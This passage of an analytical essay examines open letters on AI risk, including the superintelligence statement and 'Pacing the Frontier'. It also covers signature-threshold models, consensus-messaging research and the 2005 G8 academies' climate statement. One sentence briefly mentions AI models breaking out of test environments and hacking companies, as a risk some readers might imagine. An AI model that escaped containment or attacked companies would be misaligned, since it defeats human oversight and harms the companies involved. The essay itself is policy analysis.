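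Ball also said that he would have stayed silent if the text had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the condition about proving safety because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed that the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Drafters evidently can't always predict which version of a text will put off fewer people. Even signatories read the text differently. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted by Hardin (2026) in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, while another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban.

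More than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute announced over 15,000 signatures later that day, and a Center for AI Safety newsletter soon gave a count of over 50,000. The Institute's website showed 134,015 sometime after March 2026. The first 700 included many public figures, but most later signers were probably members of the public who found the online form.

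*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is far longer, with 33 principles. One repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. Others call for off-switches on powerful systems, tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that members of the coalition behind the declaration wrote it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. The Future of Life Institute announced it on 4 March 2026.

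Both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed this text, which is surprising if long texts lose signatories. One reason may be that each group in a coalition will accept many clauses it cares little about to get the few it wants. Faith groups got a principle protecting family and community bonds, and unions got one on sharing AI's economic benefits.

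Even so, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest US federation of unions, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement asking for stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection, neither of which the declaration mentions. A clause on collective bargaining might have driven away some conservative supporters. According to the launch announcement, over 100 individuals had endorsed the declaration besides the prominent ones it named. The declaration's website later listed 908 people and 313 organisations.

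### *Pacing the Frontier*, clause by clause

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It does not describe the tools, ask anyone to slow down now, or mention extinction. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July 2026, the day it was published, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The total rose to 1,224 the next day and to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison wrote about it. The superintelligence statement has far more signatures, at 134,015, but only employees of frontier AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

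Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises the drafters for asking for preparation instead of immediate action, writing "pace" where earlier texts had used "pause", and not spelling out how bad the danger might be. These choices let people with quite different views sign. One was Ball, who was working at OpenAI by July 2026. He explained that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. The milder request probably helped persuade him, although his job and the recent hacking incidents may also have influenced him.

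Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. It opens by admitting that a better future with AI "is not guaranteed". In Soares's view, experts actually disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the criticism and answers it line by line, agreed that the opening sentence was the weakest.

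Soares approved of the warning that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond human understanding or control. He objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because he thought it treated AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. Mowshowitz thought this objection was too harsh but would have preferred "potential upside".

They disagreed mainly about a clause on needing time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Soares suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments and hacking companies, while many signatories meant AI systems that replace humanity. He also argued that security measures and oversight would be useless against AI that rapidly improves itself. In his own version of the sentence, he wrote that society might need the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

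Mowshowitz agreed with that version and thought the word "may" should have made it acceptable. But he believed many people would not have signed the letter if it had included the word "stop", and he defended the text as "maximally ambiguous on purpose". He argued that security measures are necessary even if insufficient, and that people who accept the first point can learn the second later. He also read the clause about building on existing work as a pitch to the White House, whereas Soares saw it as an attempt to pretend that the companies had the situation under control.

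Mowshowitz defends the letter by claiming that it is on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that the drafters could not have said more without losing signatures. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing which other wordings the organisers tried and who refused them. The Asilomar organisers had at least surveyed participants on rival versions of their principles. Soares accepted that the companies' communications staff had probably fought over every word, and he was glad that the statement existed. But he thought that a field that puts everyone at risk should speak plainly, even when signatures are hard to get. He is willing to compromise, since he signed the superintelligence statement even though he would have written it differently.

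Soares feared that readers would take the ambiguous text too mildly, but the confusion it caused went the other way. ABC7 carried a CNN story under the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and Stan correctly explained that the letter asked nobody to slow down yet. The vague wording also gives lawmakers little guidance. The policy researcher Tim Fist noted that the letter does not say what form any intervention would take. Mowshowitz thought that trying to include this would have been a serious mistake, which leaves the details to whoever writes the next text.

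### Why experts wait for each other

People decide whether to sign based partly on the wording and partly on whether others will sign too. Many will say something with others that they would not say alone, because a lone critic is easier to punish or dismiss. In its introduction to the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety wrote that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks of AI, and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

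In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind of situation, with riots as one of his examples. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. If 100 experts have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the expert with threshold 0 speaks first. That is enough for the expert with threshold 1 to speak, two voices are enough for the next, and eventually all 100 have spoken.

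Now suppose that the expert with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first expert speaks, but the other 99 stay silent because each needs at least two others to speak first. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but an official would hear from one expert instead of 100. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

Willingness does not guarantee action either. If all 100 experts had a threshold of 1, they would be far more willing on average than the first group, but nobody would go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe such a group, whose members wait in frustration for someone to begin. They also retested Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in people's behaviour can make the outcome less fragile. Suppose each of the 99 silent experts in the stalled group has a 1% chance of speaking up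 regardless of the others. There is then a 63% chance that at least one of them does, and one more speaker is enough to lead all the rest to speak.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, notes that cascade models became popular as explanations of the Arab Spring uprisings. They are easier to apply after an event than before it, because nobody can observe people's thresholds directly. Some people may not have a threshold. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* "for a very simple reason: I agree with the statement" (O'Callahan, 2026, *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*).

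The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real preferences under social pressure "preference falsification." If many people do this, each underestimates how many others agree, so speaking out looks more dangerous than it is. Kuran used the idea to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part. A joint letter can also reveal hidden agreement. But once most of a team has signed, the pressure may reverse, and a colleague with doubts may sign to avoid standing out.

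### Signing on condition that others do

An organiser can avoid the problem of who signs first by collecting names privately and promising to publish only if enough people sign. In the earlier stalled group, one expert has threshold 0 and two have threshold 2. If the organiser sets a minimum of three signatures, all three can sign safely, because none of their names will be published without at least two others. Once the letter is out, three names are enough for the expert with threshold 3 to sign, and the remaining 96 follow in turn.

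A higher minimum number of signatures reassures more people at the start but is harder to reach. If the organiser waits for all 100 names, even the most cautious expert can sign immediately, but one refusal will stop the letter from appearing.

The method also depends on secrecy. If the list leaks with two names on it, those two people face the exposure they were trying to avoid. The early leak of the pause letter shows that organisers cannot always control a text. *Pacing the Frontier* also circulated before publication, and Stan credits Bloomberg with first reporting this. Whether or not its organisers had set a minimum, anyone who waited until the end of the first day could see more than 800 names.

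Granovetter's model assumes that people react to what others have already done. The political scientist Michael Chwe considered people who must decide at the same time and so have to predict each other's choices. Suppose two employees would each criticise their company if the other did, and a mutual friend has privately told each that the other is willing. Both may still stay silent, because neither knows that the other has been told, and each has to worry that the other will hold back. They need common knowledge of their willingness, which separate private messages do not create.

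In Chwe's model, people learn about each other's thresholds through their social networks. Strong ties work better when people need only a few companions, since close friends tend to know the same people and can easily establish who is willing, while weak ties reach further and work better when people need many. A public list of names can replace much of this network, because every reader sees the same names and knows that other readers can see them too.

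Google and OpenAI employees used this reasoning openly in a letter they signed in February 2026 about the Pentagon's demands for access to AI. Axios reported on the letter in *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the government use its technology for autonomous weapons or surveillance of US citizens. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

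### The "Right to Warn" letter

Signing jointly does not remove every risk to the signers. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to urge companies to be more transparent and accept criticism (Verma and Tiku, *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*). Six of them, all current or former OpenAI employees, signed anonymously.

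They had a financial reason to be careful. In a letter to Altman the following month, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote that OpenAI had routinely put clauses in employees' contracts that barred them from ever criticising the company. A departing employee who broke this rule would lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Having twelve co-signatories would not have protected anyone from such a clause, although a company might hesitate to enforce it against a thousand people.

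Anonymous signatures let people in this position join, but an official cannot ask an unnamed signatory a question or look up what they worked on, and has to trust that the organisers checked that the person exists. An unnamed colleague may also reassure other employees less than a well-known one who is visibly taking the same risk.

Nearly half of the signatories of "Right to Warn" (2024) withheld their names, compared with about 24% of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on its first day. Signing alongside more people could have made the 2026 signatories feel safer, which would explain part of the difference. Their employers' positions may also have mattered, because "Right to Warn" accused the signatories' own employers of discouraging criticism, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*.

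## How the public and lawmakers respond to expert agreement and disagreement

A joint statement can influence policy by changing what the public or lawmakers believe. Researchers have tested part of this in experiments where they tell only some participants that experts agree. Most of these experiments concern climate change. At least 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are changing the climate, but the public usually guesses a much lower figure.

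### Learning that climate scientists agree

According to the main theory in this research, the "gateway belief model", people who learn how many scientists agree first correct their estimate of the agreement. They then become surer that climate change is real and caused by humans, worry about it more, and finally want more action. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Most participants read that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, while a control group read unrelated material. Everyone answered the same questions before and after reading. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group.

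The researchers then estimated how strongly each belief in the chain was linked to the next. For example, a one-point rise in estimated agreement went with a 0.15-point rise in the belief that humans are the cause, and a one-point rise in that belief went with a 0.08-point rise in support for action. Multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results gives the model's predicted total effect, which is about half a point on a 100-point scale of support.

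Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The Gateway Belief Model*, repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans, half of whom read the message. Among those who read it, estimates of scientific agreement rose by 16.8 points, compared with 0.6 points in the control group. Support for action rose by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.03 points in the control group.

To compare questions with different scales, researchers divide such differences by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The table uses these units for the results of the 2019 experiment and two broader studies.

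| Study | Data | Perceived agreement | Belief | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Linden and colleagues | 6,301 Americans | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| van Stekelenburg and colleagues | 43 experiments | 0.55 | 0.12 | – | – |
| Večkalov and colleagues | About 7,000 people in 27 countries | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.88 means that a randomly chosen reader of the message would raise their estimate more than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 73% of the time. With an effect of 0.09, this would happen about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

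The second row comes from *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that combines the results of many experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few vaccination experiments to draw a conclusion. "Belief" in this row means belief in whichever scientific fact the experiment concerned, while in the other two rows it means the belief that humans cause climate change.

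Večkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, recruited participants largely through social media. Over two thirds had university degrees. Participants initially estimated scientific agreement at 85% on average, compared with 67% in the 2019 American sample, so they had less to learn. The researchers found weak evidence that communicating the consensus has no direct effect on support for public action.

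This result conflicts less with the American one than it appears to in the table. The 2019 study divided its effect by the variation in how much people changed their answers, which is smaller than the variation in the answers themselves. Divided by the variation in the answers, its effect on support would be about 0.05. The 27-country test gives a range of −0.03 to 0.08, so it does not rule out an effect of that size.

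Meta-analyses also differ on support for action. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021) combined 76 American experiments on many kinds of climate messages and found no effect on support, according to Večkalov and colleagues. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants and found an increase. But it estimated the model's whole chain of beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether such estimates show cause and effect.

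### Kahan's objection

Dan Kahan, who studies how cultural identity affects people's reading of evidence, reanalysed the 2015 data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017). The original paper reported that support for action rose by 1.69 points on a 101-point scale, but that figure combined people who had read the message with a control group who had not. When Kahan separated the groups, support had risen by 2.12 points more among those who read the message than in the control group. If the message had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 11% of the time.

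He also objected to the statistical model, which tested the message's effect only on people's estimates of scientific agreement. The model's later links were correlations across the whole sample, including people who never saw the message.

In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that a message can work through intermediate steps even if its overall effect is too small to detect. They blamed the uncertain results partly on the small control group, which had 115 people against 989 in the other groups. They also cited their replication with 6,301 people, in which the message clearly affected every outcome. Kahan had already criticised the use of larger samples to solve this problem, because a big enough sample can make even a trivial effect statistically significant.

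By Kahan's own figures, the message's effect on support in the 2015 experiment could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below zero to almost five points, so he had not shown that the message did nothing. The larger experiment shows that it did have an effect, at least for Americans, but a tiny one, as he had said.

The replication also leaves the chain in doubt. The researchers randomly assigned who read the message, so they know that it caused the changes in each answer, but they did not randomly assign whose worry increased. Perhaps attentive readers changed their answers more on every question, in which case worry and support would rise together even if neither affected the other.

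These experiments also measure support for action vaguely. Participants said whether "people should be doing more or less" to reduce climate change, without having to accept a tax or a regulation. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016) that asked about specific policies. Readers of a consensus message became more convinced that humans were changing the climate, but no more supportive of the policies, and the change in belief had faded after six months. The evidence for consensus messages is weakest on support for specific policies, which is what organisers of an open letter usually want.

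### Czech doctors and vaccination

Expert agreement had a larger and more lasting effect in an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, began by surveying doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which all doctors in the country must join. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines and 90% intended to get vaccinated. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, but the vaccination rate among Czech doctors later reached 88%.

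The researchers also surveyed 2,101 members of the public, who most often guessed that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines. In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of the respondents the doctors' answers and followed everyone until November.

Two weeks later, the informed group's estimate of the share of doctors who trusted the vaccines was 5 percentage points higher than the control group's. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, the share of people who had received at least one dose was about 4 percentage points higher in the informed group. The gap remained in November. Since 70–75% of the control group had been vaccinated by then, the information reduced the number of unvaccinated people by 13–16%.

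Participants reported their own vaccinations, so some could have lied to please the researchers. To check, the team had another survey company ask the same people, and asked participants for details from their official vaccination certificates. Only two people who had reported a vaccination in the main survey denied it in the second.

A 5-point change in beliefs about doctors led to a 4-point change in behaviour, while much larger changes in beliefs about climate scientists hardly affected support for action. One reason for the difference may be that the Czech participants learned what doctors themselves planned to do and could do the same. Small effects also matter more for vaccination, because each extra vaccinated person benefits even if nobody else changes their mind, whereas a slight rise in average support for climate action achieves nothing unless a politician responds to it.

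Other experiments on vaccines have given mixed results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) found that a consensus message increased support by 0.44 standard deviations, but its control group had only 43 people. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link* (2024), a similar message raised perceived agreement by around 10 percentage points, and people who perceived more agreement also supported vaccination more. But the study found no evidence that changing perceived agreement changed support.

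The Czech message also differed from an open letter because it reported a survey. Participants learned that nine in ten of the doctors who replied trusted the vaccines, so they could see how many did not, while readers of *Pacing the Frontier* could see only who had signed. The letter may still have persuaded them, but the Czech result is not direct evidence that it did.

### When the audience hears disagreement

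Scientists who disagree in public may affect opinion more than their numbers justify. Van der Linden and colleagues cite Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), who found that even a small amount of scientific dissent reduces support for environmental policy. This reaction is hard to reconcile with Finnur Dellsén's argument that a few dissenters can make a consensus more credible. Most people probably see a dissenter as evidence that the question is still open.

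The Czech public's guesses show how large this mistake can be. Only 2% of the doctors said that they did not trust the vaccines, and another 9% did not know, but most people thought that doctors were widely divided. Bartoš and colleagues suspect that the media contributed to the public's much lower estimates of doctors' trust by giving supporters and sceptics similar amounts of time, although they could not test this.

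False claims can have a similar effect. In 2025, van der Linden and other researchers reanalysed two online experiments with 207 and 755 American participants. Misinformation about the causes of climate change lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with less support for public action. Other experiments have found that a competing false claim can cancel the effect of a consensus message, but warning people about such claims in advance helps preserve that effect.

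Večkalov and colleagues tried adding a less unanimous claim to the usual climate message. One group of participants read about the 97% agreement that humans are changing the climate, and also that 88% of surveyed authors of UN climate reports considered climate change a crisis. The addition did not increase worry or support for action. The researchers suggest 88% may have been too low to convince people. But participants had already guessed 84% on average, so they may have learned little from the figure.

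These results are encouraging for joint statements when most experts agree but the public has heard mainly from the few who don't. They also suggest that one prominent critic, such as Yann LeCun in the case of the containment letter, can greatly weaken a statement's effect.

### Politics and trust in scientists

One fear is that consensus messages could backfire with people who distrust the experts. In a 2016 experiment, Cook and Lewandowsky found that a message about scientific agreement made Americans with strong free-market views more distrustful of climate scientists. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker failed to reproduce the result in a larger American sample the following year.

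Most later evidence is reassuring too. In the 27-country test, people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, because they had started with lower estimates and had further to move. Van der Linden and colleagues found the same for American conservatives in 2019, but conservatives did not change their own beliefs about climate change significantly more than liberals did.

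Van der Linden and colleagues think that conservatives accept these messages partly because most Americans regard scientists as politically neutral. Learning what scientists believe is also less threatening than being told to change one's politics, and the messages in the experiments reported a finding without proposing solutions.

An open letter that demands a law loses some of this advantage. A conservative can accept that scientists consider climate change real without accepting their views on taxes, but a letter that combines the two may lead people to judge the science by the policy. The extinction statement is closer to the messages in the experiments because it names no policy. But it does say what governments should prioritize, which is a political judgement as well as a scientific one.

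### Persuading people about AI risk

A message about AI risk cannot simply copy the climate message, because AI researchers agree much less than climate scientists do. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so some researchers must have given far higher estimates than most. A single percentage cannot show both how many researchers are concerned and how concerned they are.

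Kestin and Soares (2026) quote these figures in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of a different kind of persuasion. In March 2026, Nate Soares, whose criticism of *Pacing the Frontier* appears in the previous section, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before taking audience questions.

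Among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

These numbers are weak evidence about the wider public. The event had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and one of the researchers was trying to persuade them. It also tested detailed arguments rather than news that experts agree. But the larger changes among newcomers resemble a result of the 27-country test, in which people unfamiliar with the climate message learned the most from it.

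The Harvard survey also asked people whether they agreed with the extinction statement's wording. Agreement rose only from 93% to 96%, because hardly anyone was left to convince. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence. If most voters already accept that AI risk should be a global priority, another statement saying so can change few minds. It might still make them care more about the issue when they vote, but a question about agreement does not measure that.

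### What local officials think

Lawmakers may respond differently from the public, since they hear regularly from lobbyists and can question experts directly. But many do not feel well informed about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from US counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

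If officials resemble the participants in the consensus experiments, those who know least should learn the most from hearing that experts agree. They may also have the most trouble judging whether a letter represents the field. Most of the officials did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to investigate.

Between the two surveys, the share of officials who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support increased from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The second survey took place in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the extinction statement. The letter and statement may have contributed to the increase, but the timing alone does not establish this.

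But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and millions of people had tried it by then. Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute the rush to regulate AI to ChatGPT, though they could not rule out other influences. An experimenter could isolate the effect of expert statements by sending them to randomly chosen lawmakers and sending the rest different information.

The officials' concerns also differed from those in the best-known AI letters. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Of the policies they considered, stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, although 72% also wanted regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about the risks but agreed less about what to do. An official may therefore accept all of a letter's claims about the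 dangers of AI and still oppose the law that its signatories want.

### Whether AI companies' warnings are self-serving

Signatures from AI company leaders raise a problem of trust because the leaders profit from the technology they call dangerous. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the warnings serve the companies' interests. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He writes that tobacco companies delayed regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were already causing, and that AI companies distract politicians from present harms by talking about future ones.

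Kayser-Bril notes that in early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worried about discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. Warnings about the end of civilisation made these problems look small, and let companies present themselves as the only ones able to control their inventions. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the words of the extinction statement and praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. He adds that none of the executives who signed the pause letter followed it.

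The timing fits his theory, but it would also fit sincere warnings that von der Leyen found convincing. The executives' failure to pause is also ambiguous, because the letter asked all developers to stop together, and someone who wanted that could reasonably refuse to stop alone while competitors caught up. The interests of AI companies also cannot explain every signature. Hundreds of researchers signed the extinction statement, and Geoffrey Hinton did so only after leaving Google.

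The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that such a warning harms the speaker's own company. A company leader who says that AI could cause human extinction may frighten customers and gives politicians a reason to regulate the company, and opponents can quote the warning for years. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry, which had real catastrophes to worry about, always played down the risks of its reactors. If warning people about one's own product were an obviously good way to avoid regulation, other dangerous industries would probably have tried it.

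AI may be an exception, though, because the same warning also implies that the product is powerful. An investor who hears that a company's software could one day outwit humanity may conclude that it will be extremely valuable before then. Nuclear companies could not expect this benefit, since the risk of an explosion does not make a reactor better at generating electricity.

A company leader's signature is stronger evidence of sincere belief when signing is bad for business than when it is good publicity. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a chief executive sincerely believes AI could cause extinction. If a sincere executive would sign a warning 60% of the time and an insincere one only 10% of the time, because signing is bad for business, the signature should raise the official's estimate to 72%. If signing is good publicity and an insincere executive would sign 50% of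 the time, the estimate should rise only to 34%.

By this standard, companies gave up fairly little by signing the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing. A leading developer that signed the pause letter and meant to comply would have given up much more. An official who wants to know whether a company means its warnings could ask it to support a specific rule that would delay its own next model.

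## What academies and climate panels achieved with one voice

National science academies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have no product to sell, so officials have less reason to suspect their motives than those of AI company leaders. They have also given governments joint advice for decades, so there is a long record of what followed.

### How academies agree on a text

The US National Academies, which advise the federal government, begin a consensus study by agreeing on a written task with the sponsor, usually a government agency. They then choose a committee of unpaid experts with varied backgrounds, publish the proposed names for comment, and check for conflicts of interest. The committee hears outsiders in open meetings but debates its conclusions in private. Other experts, whose names the committee learns only at publication, review the draft. The committee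 must answer all their comments but can reject their advice. The sponsor cannot edit the report. A member who still disagrees can publish a dissent.

A joint statement by several academies is much shorter than a report and usually summarises reports that already exist. At the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of academies, reports need the agreement of an expert committee and outside review, while statements need the endorsement of a majority of member academies, according to the encyclopedia entry *Network of national academies of science, engineering and medicine*. The IAP also generally refuses to endorse another body's finished statement if it had no chance to revise the text, whereas most signatories of open letters sign without that chance.

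Academy members can also sign as individuals. In 2010, 255 of the roughly 2,100 members of the US National Academy of Sciences did so in a published letter on climate change. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, quotes the lead signatory, Peter Gleick, as saying that the organisers had asked only a small fraction of the members. The missing signatures are therefore not evidence that the other members disagreed.

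### The 2005 climate statement

In May 2001, seventeen academies published a statement in the journal *Science* that supported the IPCC's findings. According to the Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* (2001), the statement called ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, a small but essential first step. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy, had started the project. Its president, Robert May, told the BBC that every academy it approached had signed except the American one. The administration of George W. Bush had asked the US academy to review climate science, and the academy did not want to pre-empt that review.

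That review appeared the next month and confirmed that greenhouse gases were raising temperatures. According to edie's *Bush's requested climate change review confirms risks from global warming*, it left Bush "little room for complacency", but he did not return to the Kyoto Protocol, which he had abandoned earlier that year. Although he had requested the review from his own country's academy, it had no more visible effect on that decision than the seventeen foreign signatures.

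The academies tried again before the G8 summit of July 2005, which Tony Blair, the British prime minister, hosted at Gleneagles in Scotland. This time the US academy signed, as did the academies of the other G8 countries, Brazil, China and India. The 2005 text never mentions the Kyoto Protocol, which probably made it easier for the Americans to sign. Hawkins (2005), in *World scientists statement on global warming*, circulated the full text on the day it was published, 7 June. In the statement, the academies use IPCC figures to describe the evidence for warming and argue that scientists understand the problem well enough "to justify nations taking prompt action". They then make six requests, which the table compares with the declaration the G8 leaders issued a month later, *Climate Change, Clean Energy and Sustainable Development* (2005).

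| The academies' request | The leaders' declaration |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge that the threat is clear and increasing | Calls climate change "a serious and long-term challenge" |
| Launch an international study of targets for greenhouse gas concentrations | Contains no such study, but asks the International Energy Agency for advice on energy scenarios |
| Identify cost-effective steps towards substantial cuts in emissions, and recognise that delay will cost more | Promises "further action" without amounts or dates, and warns that current investments could lock in emissions for decades |
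| Help developing nations build scientific and technological capacity | Promises help with adaptation, private investment and technology transfer |
| Lead in clean energy and share the knowledge | Promises faster deployment of cleaner technologies and shared best practice |
| Mobilise scientists for more research | Leaves research to a separate action plan |

The leaders came closest to meeting the requests that were vague or required little of them. The most distinctive request, for a study of concentration targets, failed. In November, May was still asking governments to start one, according to *Robert May's Last Address to the Royal Society as President* (2005).

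### Following the statement through the negotiations

Somebody in government was using the academies' statement during the summit negotiations. Suri (2005), in *G8 SUMMIT*, reported on a leaked draft of the summit's action plan dated 14 June, one week after the statement. The draft quoted the academies' claim of "strong evidence that significant global warming is occurring", but in brackets, which meant that the countries had not agreed on it. The final declaration does not mention the academies.

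The draft was getting weaker in other ways. Shah (2005), in *Climate change plan for G8 summit diluted after Blair's US visit*, compared it with an earlier version from 3 May and found that the commitments to fund programmes had disappeared. The sentence "our world is warming" was also in dispute, and Dawn's *New US move to spoil climate accord* attributed its removal, and that of several other sentences, to the White House.

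The final text affirmed that "we know enough to act now", which resembles the academies' main claim, but it is not clear that the academies caused this. A campaigner at Friends of the Earth told Shah that the May draft, written before the academies' statement, had at least recognised the science. The British drafters probably quoted the academies to support something they already wanted to say. IEMA's *G8 lack of targets but progress made* (2005) credits a hard line from the French with avoiding a split. The leaders compromised by agreeing that human activities contribute to greenhouse gases "associated with" warming, which avoids saying outright that people cause it.

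Hopkin (2005) reported in *G8 climate plan 'lacks bite'* that environmental groups criticised the plan's lack of firm targets and timetables. AFP (2005) gave its verdict in the title *A low-key Bush gets what he wants from G8*.

US senators used the statement too. On 8 June, a spokesman for the Democrats on the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee circulated it in *National Academies of Science and Global Climate Change* (2005) and wrote that an energy bill and its amendments were already "doing most of what the Academies recommend". The Senate was due to debate the bill the following week, so the statement, then one day old, can have had very little influence on the bill.

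Later that month, the Senate rejected a cap on emissions by 60 votes to 38. A similar proposal had won 43 votes in 2003, but the 2005 version lost some votes because it added support for nuclear power. The day after the 2005 vote, senators passed a nonbinding resolution that called for mandatory limits and cited "a growing scientific consensus". AIP's *Shift in Senate Thinking on Climate Change* (2005) quotes Senator James Inhofe, an opponent, complaining that such a resolution does nothing "except offer cover". At a hearing in July, Senator Lamar Alexander told scientists that they would be much more persuasive if they united behind a single approach. He strongly supported nuclear power and may have wanted them to unite behind that.

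### The quarrel over the press release

The academies had agreed on a text but not on how to publicise it. In the Royal Society's *Clear science demands prompt action on climate change say G8 science academies* (2005), May called US climate policy "misguided" and accused the Bush administration of consistently refusing the US academy's advice. As evidence, he quoted a 1992 report in which that academy called warming a threat "sufficient to justify action now", and added his own interpretation that this meant reducing emissions.

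Bruce Alberts, the president of the US academy, was furious about the press release. Two days after publication, he wrote to Senator Larry Craig that he had not seen it in advance and that it misrepresented both the joint statement and the 1992 report (National Academy of Sciences, 2005). He had already complained to May. In an email quoted in the Reason Foundation's *National Academies' Statement on Global Warming Unravels*, he called May's remarks "misleading and political".

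Alberts did not withdraw from the statement itself, which he described as carefully prepared and consistent with his academy's own reports. He also told Craig that the academies had planned to publish in May but that preparing the text and getting it approved had taken longer than expected.

May had gone well beyond the statement, which criticises no government by name. He demanded "urgent" action, while the statement calls only for "prompt" action, as the news report *Global warming threat* pointed out. The US academy's own announcement, *Science Academies Issue Statements On Climate Change, African Development* (National Academies, 2005), noted only that the statement echoed earlier reports. The Mail & Guardian printed May's attack on Bush alongside the list of academies, so a reader could easily have assumed that all eleven agreed with him.

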